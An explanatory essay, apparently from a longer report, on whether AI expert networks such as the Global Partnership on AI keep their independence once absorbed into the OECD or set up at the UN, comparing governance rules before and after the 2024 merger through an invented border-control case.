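# Do scientific advisory networks on AI keep their independence inside intergovernmental bodies?

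## What independence means for an expert network that governments host

Governments increasingly take scientific advice on artificial intelligence (AI) from expert networks inside intergovernmental bodies. An expert network is a standing group of specialists who advise a body but do not make its decisions. An intergovernmental body is an organisation whose members are states and whose final decisions rest with those states. Examples are the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries whose ambassadors form its highest decision-making body (OECD, 2024). Absorption, the move of an expert network from its own governance into that of an intergovernmental body, raises the question of whether the experts can still reach and publish findings that their hosts dislike.

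In an invented case, an AI expert network at the OECD drafts a report on automated border control. Its main finding is that the face-recognition system used in one member state wrongly flags travellers from some countries several times as often as travellers from others. That state disputes the data and has just signed a contract for more of the machines. Someone has to decide whether to publish the report.

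The concept note for merging the Global Partnership on AI, an alliance of governments and experts, with the OECD's AI work sets out rules for that decision (GPAI, 2024). The secretariat, the permanent staff who organise a body's work and often draft its documents, writes an outline with the experts. The plenary, the meeting of all member governments that approves the body's work, comments on it. The secretariat then writes the full text in consultation with the experts and returns it to the plenary for approval and declassification, the OECD step by which member governments release a document for publication. The plenary decides by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no member objects. On paper, the state with the face-recognition contract can therefore hold the report back by itself. The co-chairs of the expert groups attend as observers, so they can argue for the report but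 cannot vote.

A host organisation can also publish a report without endorsing all of it. For *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen (2018) interviewed 35 senior staff of the World Health Organization (WHO). One described printing a caveat that the opinions are the experts' and not WHO's, which lets the experts speak and protects WHO from possible attacks by member states. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that governments could add a dissenting footnote to a report they disagree with.

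### The bodies in question

The debate centers on three AI bodies and one older climate panel. The OECD (2024) reports that France and Canada announced the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2019 and that it began in 2020 with a secretariat at the OECD. (In European Union law, GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) ONE AI was the OECD's network of AI experts until July 2024, when its members and GPAI's experts became one community.

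The International AI Safety Report, or Safety Report, is an expert assessment of the risks of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. The UK government launched the report with twenty-eight countries and the European Union, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues recount in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*.

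The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, was created in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its forty members serve in a personal capacity and must give the Assembly one summary report a year. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026.

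The usual model for an AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments founded in 1988. Scientists write its assessments, and 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line before publication.

### Three parts of independence

People who call a government-hosted expert network independent may mean any of three different things. The first is freedom to choose its questions. The second is independence of findings, meaning the experts can state and publish their conclusions no matter who dislikes them. The third is security of existence, meaning the network can expect to keep its mandate, budget and staff after an unwelcome report.

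In the border-control case, a plenary veto takes away the network's freedom to state its findings. If the plenary had instead kept border control off the work programme, there would be no finding to veto and no dispute for outsiders to notice. If the report were published in full but the network's funding stopped a year later, the network would lose only its security of existence.

A network may not need all three. A doctor doesn't choose what patients complain of but can still give an honest diagnosis. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, take on the job of finding consensus. It attributes the IPCC's credibility partly to governments' deep involvement in selecting experts and setting the scope of the work, provided that the scientists remain independent. But a government, unlike a patient, sometimes has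 a reason to keep experts away from a problem.

A definition of independence also has to specify from whom. The WHO staff who spoke to Gopinathan and colleagues wanted committees to be autonomous from the organisation that convenes them, the institutions where their members work, and those who receive the advice. For an AI network, the relevant parties are states, the host's staff, companies and private funders.

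States can pressure experts both as recipients of the advice and as employers of some of the people who write it. WHO staff said they often have to remind members that they do not represent their governments.

The influence of the host's own staff is easier to overlook. They prepare the background papers and write up the advice, and one WHO official admitted that it was hard not to tell a committee what its report should contain. Other officials wanted staff to do more, since experts may not know which points are politically sensitive. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the same worry at the UN in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writing that governments also wanted to insulate the UN Panel from the UN system because UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds.

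Companies matter more in AI than in most fields because they do so much of the research. An expert on a company's payroll has a conflict of interest, a financial or other tie that could bias the expert's judgement or seem to. Barring such experts is not enough to make a panel independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that a panel's independence also depends on whose evidence it admits, and much of the evidence about AI systems comes from the firms that build them.

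Private funders can do harm without making any demands. One WHO official gave the example of a donor who funds both the writing of a treatment guideline and a trial that bears on it.

A network that distances itself from one of these parties often becomes closer to another. A network that refuses company and foundation money will probably depend on government money, and one that excludes government officials may have to recruit from industry.

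### Five levers

A host, meaning the member states and the secretariat together, can steer experts in five ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Lever | What the host controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who sits on the network | A ministry nominates only engineers who helped to build its own AI programme. |
| Agenda | Which questions the experts take up | The plenary drops "AI in policing" from the work programme and keeps "AI in farming". |
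| Approval of text | What wording comes out, if any | A delegation lets a summary pass once "causes" has become "may contribute to". |
| Money and staff | The budget, and the people who organise and draft | The secretariat moves the two analysts who know the subject to another project a month before the deadline. |
| Continuation of the mandate | Whether the network exists next year | After an awkward report, the member states let the network's three-year term run out. |

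Governments can limit a network's freedom to choose questions by setting its agenda, and its freedom to state findings by approving its text. Their control over its money and mandate makes its existence less secure, and may also affect its findings, since experts who know that renewal is approaching might soften a sentence without being asked. Influence through appointments is the hardest to observe because it happens before anyone has written anything, and the people selected may be entirely sincere. Approval of text is easier to observe because someone can compare the draft with the final version.

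A network can be independent in one respect and constrained in another. The UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation has existed since 1955 and gets steady money from the UN's regular budget, according to Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*. Its funding and survival look about as secure as an expert body's can be. But thirty-one designated states nominate its experts, and its mandate limits it to the science of radiation, so it cannot take up economic effects or policy options. The IPCC covers a much wider subject, including the economics of climate change and possible responses to it. Its funding is less secure, since it draws on UN agencies and voluntary contributions, and Velasco and colleagues warn that dependence on donors may influence its priorities. (Velasco heads AI policy at the UN's digital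 office, so the brief is partly an insider's account.)

It therefore makes more sense to ask how a host can influence each body, how strong that influence is, and which of the four parties is behind it than to ask whether the body is independent.

### Independence and influence

The five levers affect what experts are able to say. A network with complete freedom on all of them could still produce reports that nobody reads or acts on.

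The best-known account of why some scientific advice gets used comes from research on the environment and development. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) drew on earlier literature, workshops with scientists and officials, and four sets of cases: groundwater in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, international crop research, and North Atlantic fisheries. A journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), gave the argument its standard form. In this account, information has to be salient, credible and legitimate to the people who might use it. It is salient if it is relevant to the choices they face, credible if they see it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and legitimate if they think the process that produced it was unbiased and fair to everyone's concerns.

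Credibility, salience and legitimacy are perceptions, and they vary with the audience. A state geological survey may look authoritative to state officials but ignorant of local conditions to the landowners whose wells it describes. Advice must reach a threshold on each test, so doing well on two does not make up for failing the third. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which was written for the parties to the biodiversity convention but largely ignored by them because it did not address their questions. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries questioned the legitimacy of the process because it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

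A step that helps an expert network pass one test can make it harder to pass another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will probably be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Excluding officials makes the network look less political, but it then risks answering questions that nobody in government has. Barring sceptics or unorthodox experts may protect the network's credibility among scientists, but those left out, and the governments that sympathise with them, may call the process rigged.

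Sometimes the tests do not conflict. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and water managers had a large say over the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do to the aquifer. Federal geologists built the model, kept control of the modelling and put the model through peer review. Local intermediaries who answered to both sides kept them talking. Cash and colleagues think such arrangements work better than isolation, but concede they have found no formula for the balance. The Nebraska farmers also wanted the answer, unlike the government in the border-control case.

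In this scheme, independence matters mostly because it affects credibility. Few readers can check a technical finding for themselves, so they judge it by who took part, which organisation stood behind it, and whether interests seem to have shaped the result. Visible independence therefore helps a report persuade them, but a network may be more or less independent than it appears. Gopinathan and colleagues saw this problem when they applied the three tests to WHO. They replaced "credibility" with "quality" because they were looking for design features that produce sound advice, whatever outsiders think of it.

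Morse and colleagues make this trade quite openly in their design for the UN Panel on AI. Experts with no current ties to industry or government would draft the annual report, while a council of forty states would approve the list of experts, make recommendations on the budget and approve the final text. They argue that this indirect political influence makes countries more likely to find the work relevant and publicize it. They limit the influence by dropping the consensus rule. A state on the council that disliked the border-control finding could attach a footnote, but it would need two thirds of the council to change the sentence.

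Deciding how much influence to give up for how much freedom is partly a political judgement, and the participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treated it as one. They wanted an assessment body that was well shielded from commercial and geopolitical pressure but also had the legitimacy that comes from broad participation. Governments divided over the same point when they negotiated the UN Panel. According to Oweke, developing countries asked for a light channel through which governments could guide the panel, and richer countries fervently opposed any such channel. The resolution the General Assembly adopted contains no council of states.

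## How the Global Partnership on AI's experts became part of the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI began as a plan for an AI version of the IPCC. In June 2018 Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and French President Emmanuel Macron announced that they wanted to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The mandate Trudeau published that December covered topics from data collection to geopolitics and called for the panel to produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members". If "members" meant countries, as it later did in the Partnership, governments would have chosen many of the questions from the start.

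*The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reported that the founders modelled the panel on the IPCC and expected the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, to set it up. *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (Government of Canada, 2019) still used the panel's original name in May 2019. That August, *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), an editorial in *Nature*, said that the group "should be supported and shielded from undue influence".

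Under the plan officials drafted that autumn, a ruling council that included ministers would oversee the expert groups, together with a steering committee and a plenary of experts, according to Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019). The OECD would act as secretariat and organise the agendas and work plans, and centres in Paris and Montreal would support the experts. French and Canadian officials did most of the negotiating, and by then they were calling the body the Global Partnership on AI. Macron told a Paris conference in October that AI could not be left to private companies, or to governments that did not share "our common values". He publicly worried about influence from industry and rival states, while ministers from friendly states would sit on the council.

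The United States was the only G7 member to stay out of GPAI. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group could be "too heavy-handed" and hold back the development of AI. Its advice would not be binding, so she must have been worried about what it might recommend and who might listen. Parker also thought it would duplicate work at the OECD, which already had its own network of AI experts and a set of AI principles that she did not find too restrictive. Four years later GPAI's experts moved to the OECD, though by then the pressing reasons were an expiring contract and the cost of running two secretariats.

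The United States helped to narrow the experts' agenda before any of them had started work. It joined when the partnership launched on 28 May 2020, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, credited a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope. He said the US had made it clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", according to the Inquirer's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) set the same limit. Under them, the partnership works on applying AI, leaves high-level norms and policy to others and stays away from national defence.

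The fifteen founders published their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) in June. They created four working groups of experts, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and asked for quick work on COVID-19. GPAI's 2022 terms still used some of the IPCC's language. They have GPAI assess information "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", which is the IPCC's wording, and include options for "adaptation and mitigation", a phrase from climate policy. But the experts spent most of their time on applied projects, of which there were eighteen in 2023 according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). One project worked towards standard contract terms for sharing AI data and models. Such work is probably less likely to embarrass a government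 than an IPCC-style assessment of AI's effects on its citizens.

### What governments controlled before 2024

Governments already appointed the experts and approved their themes and work plans before the merger, so the old network was not free of government control either. Each member could nominate up to three experts, and anyone with relevant expertise could apply with a CV and a statement of interest. The Executive Council, where officials from every member government sat, appointed the experts on the advice of a Steering Committee. Experts served as individuals for renewable three-year terms and did not have to be citizens of a member country. The Council could drop an expert it judged to have a conflict of interest or to have acted against GPAI's shared values.

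The experts had more say over the agenda than over their own appointment. Their working groups proposed projects, and the Steering Committee turned the proposals into a yearly work plan. Governments and experts each held six of the committee's twelve seats. Decisions required a two-thirds majority, so when everyone voted, each side needed at least two votes from the other to pass anything. The plan then went to the Executive Council, and the themes behind it went to a council of ministers. Both councils also decided by two-thirds majority whenever a member objected, so a government that disliked a project needed enough allies to deny the plan that majority.

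Governments had no vote on the text of a report. For each project, the working group picked at least three Project Leads from among its experts, and all the leads had to approve the result. The report listed every expert who had approved it, and those experts alone took responsibility for it. Governments received working drafts for comment. Ministers then "welcomed and discussed" the finished work and could issue a public statement based on it. A disclaimer in each publication stated whose views it contained.

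If a GPAI working group had written the report on automated border control in 2023, the state with the face-recognition contract could have objected to the draft in writing and complained at the ministerial meeting, but it could not have stopped publication. Its best chance to block the report would have come a year earlier, when the project was still an item in the work plan.

Any member government could veto significant funding or other support that an outside organisation wanted to give a project. The national centres that helped the experts had to notify governments of such arrangements in advance. One state could therefore have blocked a foundation's grant that an expert group needed to collect its own data on border systems.

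The OECD's staff had little control over the experts. The 2022 terms kept GPAI's OECD-hosted secretariat out of the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. The centres in Montreal, Paris and later Tokyo helped with the projects, and the governments of Canada, France and Japan paid for them.

In practice a member could redirect the experts without a vote. Inma Martinez chaired the Multistakeholder Expert Group, the body to which all GPAI experts belonged. In her opening letter to the 2023 annual report she described how American members, after the release of ChatGPT, asked for a quick analysis of the risks of generative AI, and "encouraged" her to shift the group's activities. The experts held a town hall with governments that May. It produced a new project on the safety of generative AI, called SAFE. Martinez presented the episode as a success, since the group could react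 quickly because she had a direct line to one government. The request was also a sensible one, and an expert body that had ignored generative AI in early 2023 would have looked out of touch. But the members who got the quick response were those of a powerful state with access to the chair. (She sat on the group as an expert whom a member government had nominated.)

### The hosting agreement runs out

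The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that expired in December 2023. Members negotiated over a replacement that year but failed to agree. GPAI's concept note on these events gives no reason for the failure. The members extended the old arrangement to 30 June 2024 to gain time, and a working group of eighteen governments met five times between January and May to find a permanent solution.

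The group told the Executive Council that GPAI could either keep its governance and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The first option would have left the experts' powers unchanged. On 7 March the Council chose the second and listed four priorities for the detailed plan, which did not include the experts' freedom to publish. The priorities were to keep GPAI's identity and brand, include more countries, make sure that operations served the members, and make it easier to engage with experts and develop varied outputs.

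The merger made financial sense. GPAI and the OECD's own AI programme did overlapping work with separate staffs. Each GPAI member was paying €54,000 a year towards the secretariat. Under the merger, the OECD's core budget would cover most of the cost, and countries outside the OECD would pay €20,000. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, told Science|Business that the change gave the work "an institutional home" and would make joining cheaper for developing countries. The six GPAI members outside the OECD (India, Brazil, Argentina, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore) gained equal standing with OECD countries in the new body, and the planners were arranging for citizens of those six countries to apply for jobs in its secretariat.

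The Executive Council approved the concept note on 26 June and sent it to ministers, who had until 28 June to comment. Silence would count as approval. The OECD dates the public announcement to a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. The note describes the governments' deliberations in some detail but mentions no consultation with the experts. Under the transition plan, they were to be informed once the partnership existed. Some may well have spoken up through the Steering Committee, where experts still held half the seats.

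The members used their power over whether the network continued, though in an unusual way. No government is on record as wanting to punish the experts for a report. The network depended on a fixed-term contract, and when that contract lapsed, the members could rewrite every other rule at the same time.

### The rules before and after

The table compares the 2022 terms with the concept note.

| Lever | Before the merger | After the merger |
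|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Governments nominate experts or experts nominate themselves. The Executive Council appoints them for renewable three-year terms. | Governments nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others. Experts face no time limit. |
| Agenda | Experts propose themes and projects and hold 6 of 12 seats on the committee that drafts the work plan. Governments approve the plan by two thirds if anyone objects. | The plenary adopts the programme of work by consensus. Co-chairs of the expert groups sit on a Steering Group that prepares proposals but decides nothing. |
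| Approval of text | The experts who lead a project approve its report. Governments comment on drafts. | The secretariat drafts in consultation with experts. The plenary approves and declassifies by consensus. |
| Money and staff | Members fund the secretariat in equal shares, and it stays out of substance. National centres support the experts. | The OECD's core budget pays most of the cost. The secretariat coordinates the experts and writes the documents. |
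| Continuation | The secretariat depends on a hosting agreement with an end date. Governments can close a working group if the Steering Committee proposes it. | The partnership has no end date. The secretariat reviews which expert groups to keep, in consultation with the Steering Group. |

The biggest change is that the plenary, rather than the experts who wrote a report, now approves the text. The secretariat, which used to write none of a report, now writes the first draft. In the border-control case, an official would now write up the experts' finding before any government read it. The official may improve the prose and the argument, but may also, with the plenary in mind, soften what the draft says about the state with the contract.

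The experts also lost their annual report. Under the 2022 terms, an editorial committee of experts wrote an overview of AI developments each year and submitted it to ministers under the group's own name. The concept note includes no such report, and ministers would instead adopt their own statement at their yearly meeting.

The old terms described GPAI's experts as individuals who represented no country or organisation, though officials made up 6 per cent of the 150 experts in 2023. The concept note describes the new expert community as an "informal group" that includes officials from national governments, who are "often" in charge of their country's AI strategy. This matters most when the group discusses a government programme, because the officials who can best explain a national strategy are also the least free to criticise it.

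The experts also lost a formal way to call a member country to account. Under the 2022 terms, the Steering Committee could vote by simple majority to review whether a country was living up to GPAI's shared values. Six experts and one government could have started such a review, and two thirds of the ministers could then have expelled the country. Using this procedure would have been a drastic step, and the experts may never have considered it. The concept note contains no such procedure.

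The experts also gained a standing place in the plenary for their co-chairs. Under the old rules, experts attended the governments' council meetings only by invitation. The network can now plan further ahead, because its host has its own budget and there is no hosting agreement to renew. The experts gave up much of one part of their independence, the freedom to state findings, in exchange for more of another, security of existence. They also have less of the third part, the freedom to choose their questions, which they never fully had.

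### A side door for unapproved work

Under the plan, experts can bypass the plenary by carrying out a project outside the official programme of work and publishing the result under a separate, affiliated brand with its own logo and colours. They must first inform member governments of their plans through the secretariat. Governments then have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the use of the brand. The partnership's budget does not fund these projects.

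On paper this route protects the experts, because members can only comment. But the concept note doesn't specify what happens if a government comments that it wants the project stopped. The experts must also find their own funding, most likely from one of the three national centres, which depend on public money from Canada, France and Japan. Under this route, no single member could veto the border-control report, but the report would depend on the funder's goodwill. If the state with the contract is one of those three, the experts may need to look for funding elsewhere.

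The centres now run GPAI Associated Projects, nine of them under the 2026 work plan, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. One mentors teams trying to put responsible AI into practice, and another advises governments on sharing their data. Others involve students, build data sets for less common languages, or link laboratories that study AI in the workplace. None of the projects described on the page sets out to judge a particular government or company. Their stated purpose is to inform GPAI's policy discussions and help members reach consensus, so they may include little that the plenary would have refused.

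### Working inside ONE AI

GPAI's experts joined ONE AI, a network that the OECD had created in 2019 to advise one of its committees. The committee renewed the network's mandate every year. Under the terms of reference that the OECD issued in July 2024, the month of the merger, ONE AI's experts advise as volunteers and produce no official guidance. Governments and stakeholder bodies for business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community nominate most of them.

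Experts serve one-year terms. Around December each year, a group's co-chairs decide whom to keep, based on attendance, contribution and the skills the group needs next. National delegations can recommend renewing their nominees or propose someone else, and the secretariat may tell them how often their nominee attended. The secretariat also selects the co-chairs, after consulting member countries. The co-chairs can drop an awkward expert without a dismissal by letting the term lapse. The same rules also remove people who have stopped coming to meetings, which is probably their most common use in a large volunteer network.

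Under the terms, co-chairs aim for full consensus among the experts, but "rough consensus" is enough, meaning that more than half of the participants agree. If a group cannot reach even that, the secretariat may still use the discussion in a report but must describe the disagreement neutrally. An outvoted minority has no right to publish its own statement alongside the report. The secretariat drafts the reports and must accurately reflect the group's "deliberations and choices". A bare majority of experts can therefore advance a conclusion, but under the concept note one government can stop it.

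The confidentiality rule may matter more than any of this. Participants may not release material they receive as members of a group unless its source has authorised them to. They also may not disclose the group's discussions or use its documents for any other purpose. Most committees need a rule like this because people speak more freely when they won't be quoted. But combined with a plenary veto, it could keep the public from learning that a finding had been dropped. If the plenary rejected the border-control report, the experts who wrote it could presumably still write up their own earlier research, but they could not publish the group's draft or describe the argument that led to its rejection. Under GPAI's old terms, the chairs decided what was confidential, and the rules called for public summaries of the discussions at every level, from working groups to the council.

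It is unclear whether ONE AI's terms bind the merged community. They cover ONE AI by name and make no provision for GPAI's former experts. They also set a one-year term, whereas the plan in the concept note was to have no time limits. The OECD still had the ONE AI terms on its website in March 2026, so they are the best available guide to how the experts work.

### What has come out since the merger

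The partnership has grown since 2024. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists 46 countries and the European Union as members, with more than 500 experts. The OECD's page on the centres still lists 44 countries and 240 or more experts, so the two pages' figures may cover different groups. A country that wants to join must show that it can nominate knowledgeable experts, so the network's growth is tied to governments' power to appoint them. Each new member also adds a government that can object to a report.

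Some of the last work under the old rules came out after the merger. The OECD's archive page *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work* contains four reports dated December 2024. According to a notice on the page, the experts planned the reports before the merger and member governments did not approve them. The reports give a good idea of what the old rules allowed. GPAI's experts worked with Fairwork, a project at the Oxford Internet Institute, to reassess the OECD's own AI principles with more weight on pay, conditions and representation. They then applied the result to two named companies, Amazon in Britain and Sama, which employs people in Kenya and Uganda to label data for AI systems.

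The reports were not necessarily hostile. The OECD's summary of the Sama study describes significant improvements in pay, contracts and management after the company applied the revised principles. But a project like this would now be harder to publish under the main GPAI brand. All of the governments in the plenary have endorsed the principles that the experts set out to revise. These governments include the United States, where Amazon has its headquarters, and Britain, where the experts studied it. Perhaps none of them would have objected, but under the old rules the experts did not need to check first.

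The SAFE project from the 2023 town hall also led to a published report on the technical trustworthiness of generative AI models. The report was part of the 2024 work plan, and GPAI (2025) listed it in September 2025. In February 2026, a text on data for AI training appeared on the Paris centre's page. In it, GPAI (2026) described opt-out protocols, licensing agreements and similar measures as only partial remedies. This finding is critical, but no single government is responsible for the situation it describes. Both publications carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own, but so do other items in the OECD's catalogue, so the disclaimer does not show whether governments approved the text.

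The partnership's ministers have given the clearest account of what its members want from it. They met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, chaired by Singapore and South Korea, and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members. The key projects listed in their statement (GPAI, 2026) include better tracking of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, wider use of a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, a toolkit for governments writing AI policy, and analysis of AI agents and of AI in farming. Ministers also praised the partnership for bringing technical issues to policymakers' attention. They welcomed an update on this work from the OECD secretariat, and the three centres gave a shorter one. In the old partnership, ministers would have received the experts' annual report.

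Much of this is useful, and the reporting scheme in particular might reveal facts that companies would rather keep quiet. The list still leans towards databases and toolkits, which seldom require a government to accept an unwelcome conclusion about itself. But these are ministers' priorities, and ministers might have drawn up much the same list in 2022, so a direct comparison with the experts' reports on Amazon and Sama can't show that the work has become tamer.

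Neither the Council's statement nor the OECD's pages about the partnership record a dissent, a refused report or a finding against a member. This is weak evidence either way, because ministers rarely mention disagreements in a joint statement, and the public would not learn of a report that failed in the plenary if its authors kept to the confidentiality rule. A fairer test would compare reports on the same subject, such as working conditions in the AI supply chain, from before and after July 2024 to see whether the later ones still name companies and countries. Experts who have worked under both sets of rules could best explain any difference. Martinez's letter is candid about how the old group dealt with governments, but it dates from November 2023, before the negotiations over the hosting agreement had led to a merger.

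## Three views on whether absorption costs experts their independence

People who agree on what GPAI's new rules mean can still disagree about whether its experts lost anything important. Some expect governments to use a veto, and so think the network can no longer publish freely. Others watched the old partnership run short of money and think the network finally has a home. A third view is that the choice of host matters less than the clauses in the concept note, which the members could have written differently.

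Many of the people who hold these views had to state them in 2025, when UN members spent eight months negotiating how much access governments should have to the UN Panel.

### Keep governments out

The case for keeping governments at a distance runs like this:

1. Some accurate findings about AI will embarrass a government or cost it money.
2. A government that can approve the text, choose the experts or cut the budget has the means to weaken or stop such a finding.
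3. Governments use those means when enough is at stake, because delegates answer to their own capitals and not to the panel.
4. Experts notice this. After a fight or two they leave out what will not pass, and then no government needs to object.
5. Readers cannot see what the experts left out, so they have reason to doubt what remains.
6. Experts who want to state their findings freely therefore need a home that governments do not control.

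A veto lets a government block findings that embarrass it, but whether governments use it that way is a matter of evidence. Velasco and colleagues list government involvement among the IPCC's trade-offs, but say only that it may shape what a summary emphasises or softens. Tucker and colleagues call the line-by-line approval of that summary the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem", ahead of its funding. Oweke, who on the whole admires the IPCC, writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. None of them counts how many sentences were altered.

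The claim about self-censorship is harder to test. Drafts don't show the sentences an expert never wrote, and the expert may sincerely have come to think them too weak to include. The claim also becomes circular if open fights are taken as evidence that governments interfere and quiet meetings as evidence that experts have given up, because no record could then count against it. Testing it requires comparing what experts wrote for a panel with what they published elsewhere on the same subject.

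Pouget and colleagues applied the argument to AI in August 2024, a year before the UN Panel existed. Two assessments were expected at the time, a broad one at the UN and a narrower report on risks that had come out of the Bletchley summit. They warned that giving both to one UN host could reduce the risk report's "speed, focus, and independence", the first two of which can suffer even if no government interferes with the findings.

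Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and that of IPBES, its biodiversity equivalent, at three. A report on AI produced on either schedule would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. The long cycles leave time for extensive review, as Oweke also points out, so a faster panel gives up some scrutiny.

The worry about focus looks reasonable given what governments later asked for. *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), issued on 19 February by China and the Group of 77 (G77), the bloc of developing countries for which Oweke negotiated, suggested topics for the UN Panel. Five concerned opportunities, two concerned governance and only one, "Potential risks of emerging systems", concerned risks. The list was explicitly incomplete. For a country with few data centres, what AI could do for its clinics may well be the more urgent question, but a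 report on the dangers of advanced AI would have had to compete for space under such a mandate.

At the UN, the governments on this side were mostly rich ones. Oweke, who negotiated opposite them, reports that they "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Their public language is milder, and almost any delegation could have endorsed it. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the European Union asked for scientific excellence, independence and integrity, and Britain named trust in the Panel's independence among the "essential ingredients" of its work, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

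Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, quotes Iran's position that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and adds that other governments quietly agreed. Rahimi-Midani, an environmental scientist who has worked with several UN agencies, thinks that if political bargaining overrides merit, the UN's AI panel could lose its credibility before it publishes anything.

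The rich countries' position at the UN seems inconsistent with what many of them did at the OECD, where in June 2024 they accepted a plan that lets any one member block a GPAI report. Perhaps they trust a plenary of mostly like-minded states not to abuse that power. If so, they objected at the UN more to particular governments than to governments as such. That wouldn't refute the argument, but an expert at the OECD might reasonably ask why it shouldn't apply there too.

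### Bring governments in

People who want governments inside these networks can point to GPAI's troubles. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary published two months after the OECD announced the merger, traced those troubles to the partnership's structure, budget and mission.

The structure put all the substantive work under two centres, in Montreal and Paris. Other members had no clear way to contribute and came to feel that Canada and France were in charge. The arrangement also hurt the budget, because governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre. To attract members, the founders had also implied that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Staff left often, and the work lost momentum.

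Experts and governments understood GPAI's mission differently. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy. Governments, including the United States and some large European countries, insisted that policy belonged to officials meeting in places like the OECD, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced few useful outputs. Meanwhile the OECD, with help from ONE AI, developed a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way to track AI incidents, which attracted experts who wanted to see results.

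In general terms, the argument for bringing governments in goes as follows:

1. An expert network has no power of its own, so its findings change things only if governments act on them.
2. Governments act more readily on answers to questions they asked, from experts they helped to choose.
3. Governments that had no part in the work treat it as somebody else's.
4. A network also needs a clear mandate and several years of guaranteed money, and the likely alternatives to shared public funding are technology companies or a few rich states, which attach conditions.
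5. Governments will not go on paying for work over which they have no say.
6. A network that keeps its distance therefore ends up unread or broke, and either fate costs it more than government approval of its text would.

Brookings estimates that a new international body would cost five to seven million US dollars a year, with funding guaranteed for five years. That is a small sum for a government, but it would have to come out of another budget.

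In this account, the merger gives the experts the access to policymakers that they lacked. Their work now reaches the OECD's working party on AI governance, which supports the committee that drafts policy recommendations. They can take part in discussions, see most documents and talk to governments directly. Brookings was predicting these benefits, because the new partnership had barely started. The commentary does not consider what happens when a member dislikes a report.

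GPAI's failures cannot show what happens to experts who stay outside, because governments were always involved: their council appointed the experts and approved the yearly plan. Members could also have fixed its three faults without giving the plenary a veto over reports, by sharing control of the centres, agreeing a five-year budget and writing a clearer mandate. In 2024, though, the money and the veto came together, and people who want governments inside would say they usually do.

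The dispute over the mission can also support the opposite view. Brookings treats it as a misunderstanding that better drafting would have prevented, but a critic could say that governments had ruled out policy recommendations from the start and the experts were slow to find out. Brookings even attributes the partnership's name to government pressure, saying that the "International Panel" became a "Global Partnership" because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC. French and Canadian officials were already using the new name in autumn 2019, so any American objection must have come during the negotiations.

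Developing countries had different reasons for wanting governments involved in scientific panels. Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, explain that rich countries treat the autonomy of science as a core value, while many people in poorer countries see "autonomous" science as research by the rich North, for the North. On that view, a panel with no formal role for governments isn't neutral, because its members will come mostly from countries that already have the laboratories and journals, whereas a government plenary gives Senegal the same vote as Germany.

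Brookings and the G77 agree that governments should take part but disagree about which ones. Brookings favours small groups of like-minded countries because they move quickly and avoid gridlock. It advised the UN against building a new organisation and warned against making inclusivity the sole objective. The G77 wanted a new UN body in which every state had a say.

### What developing countries asked for at the UN

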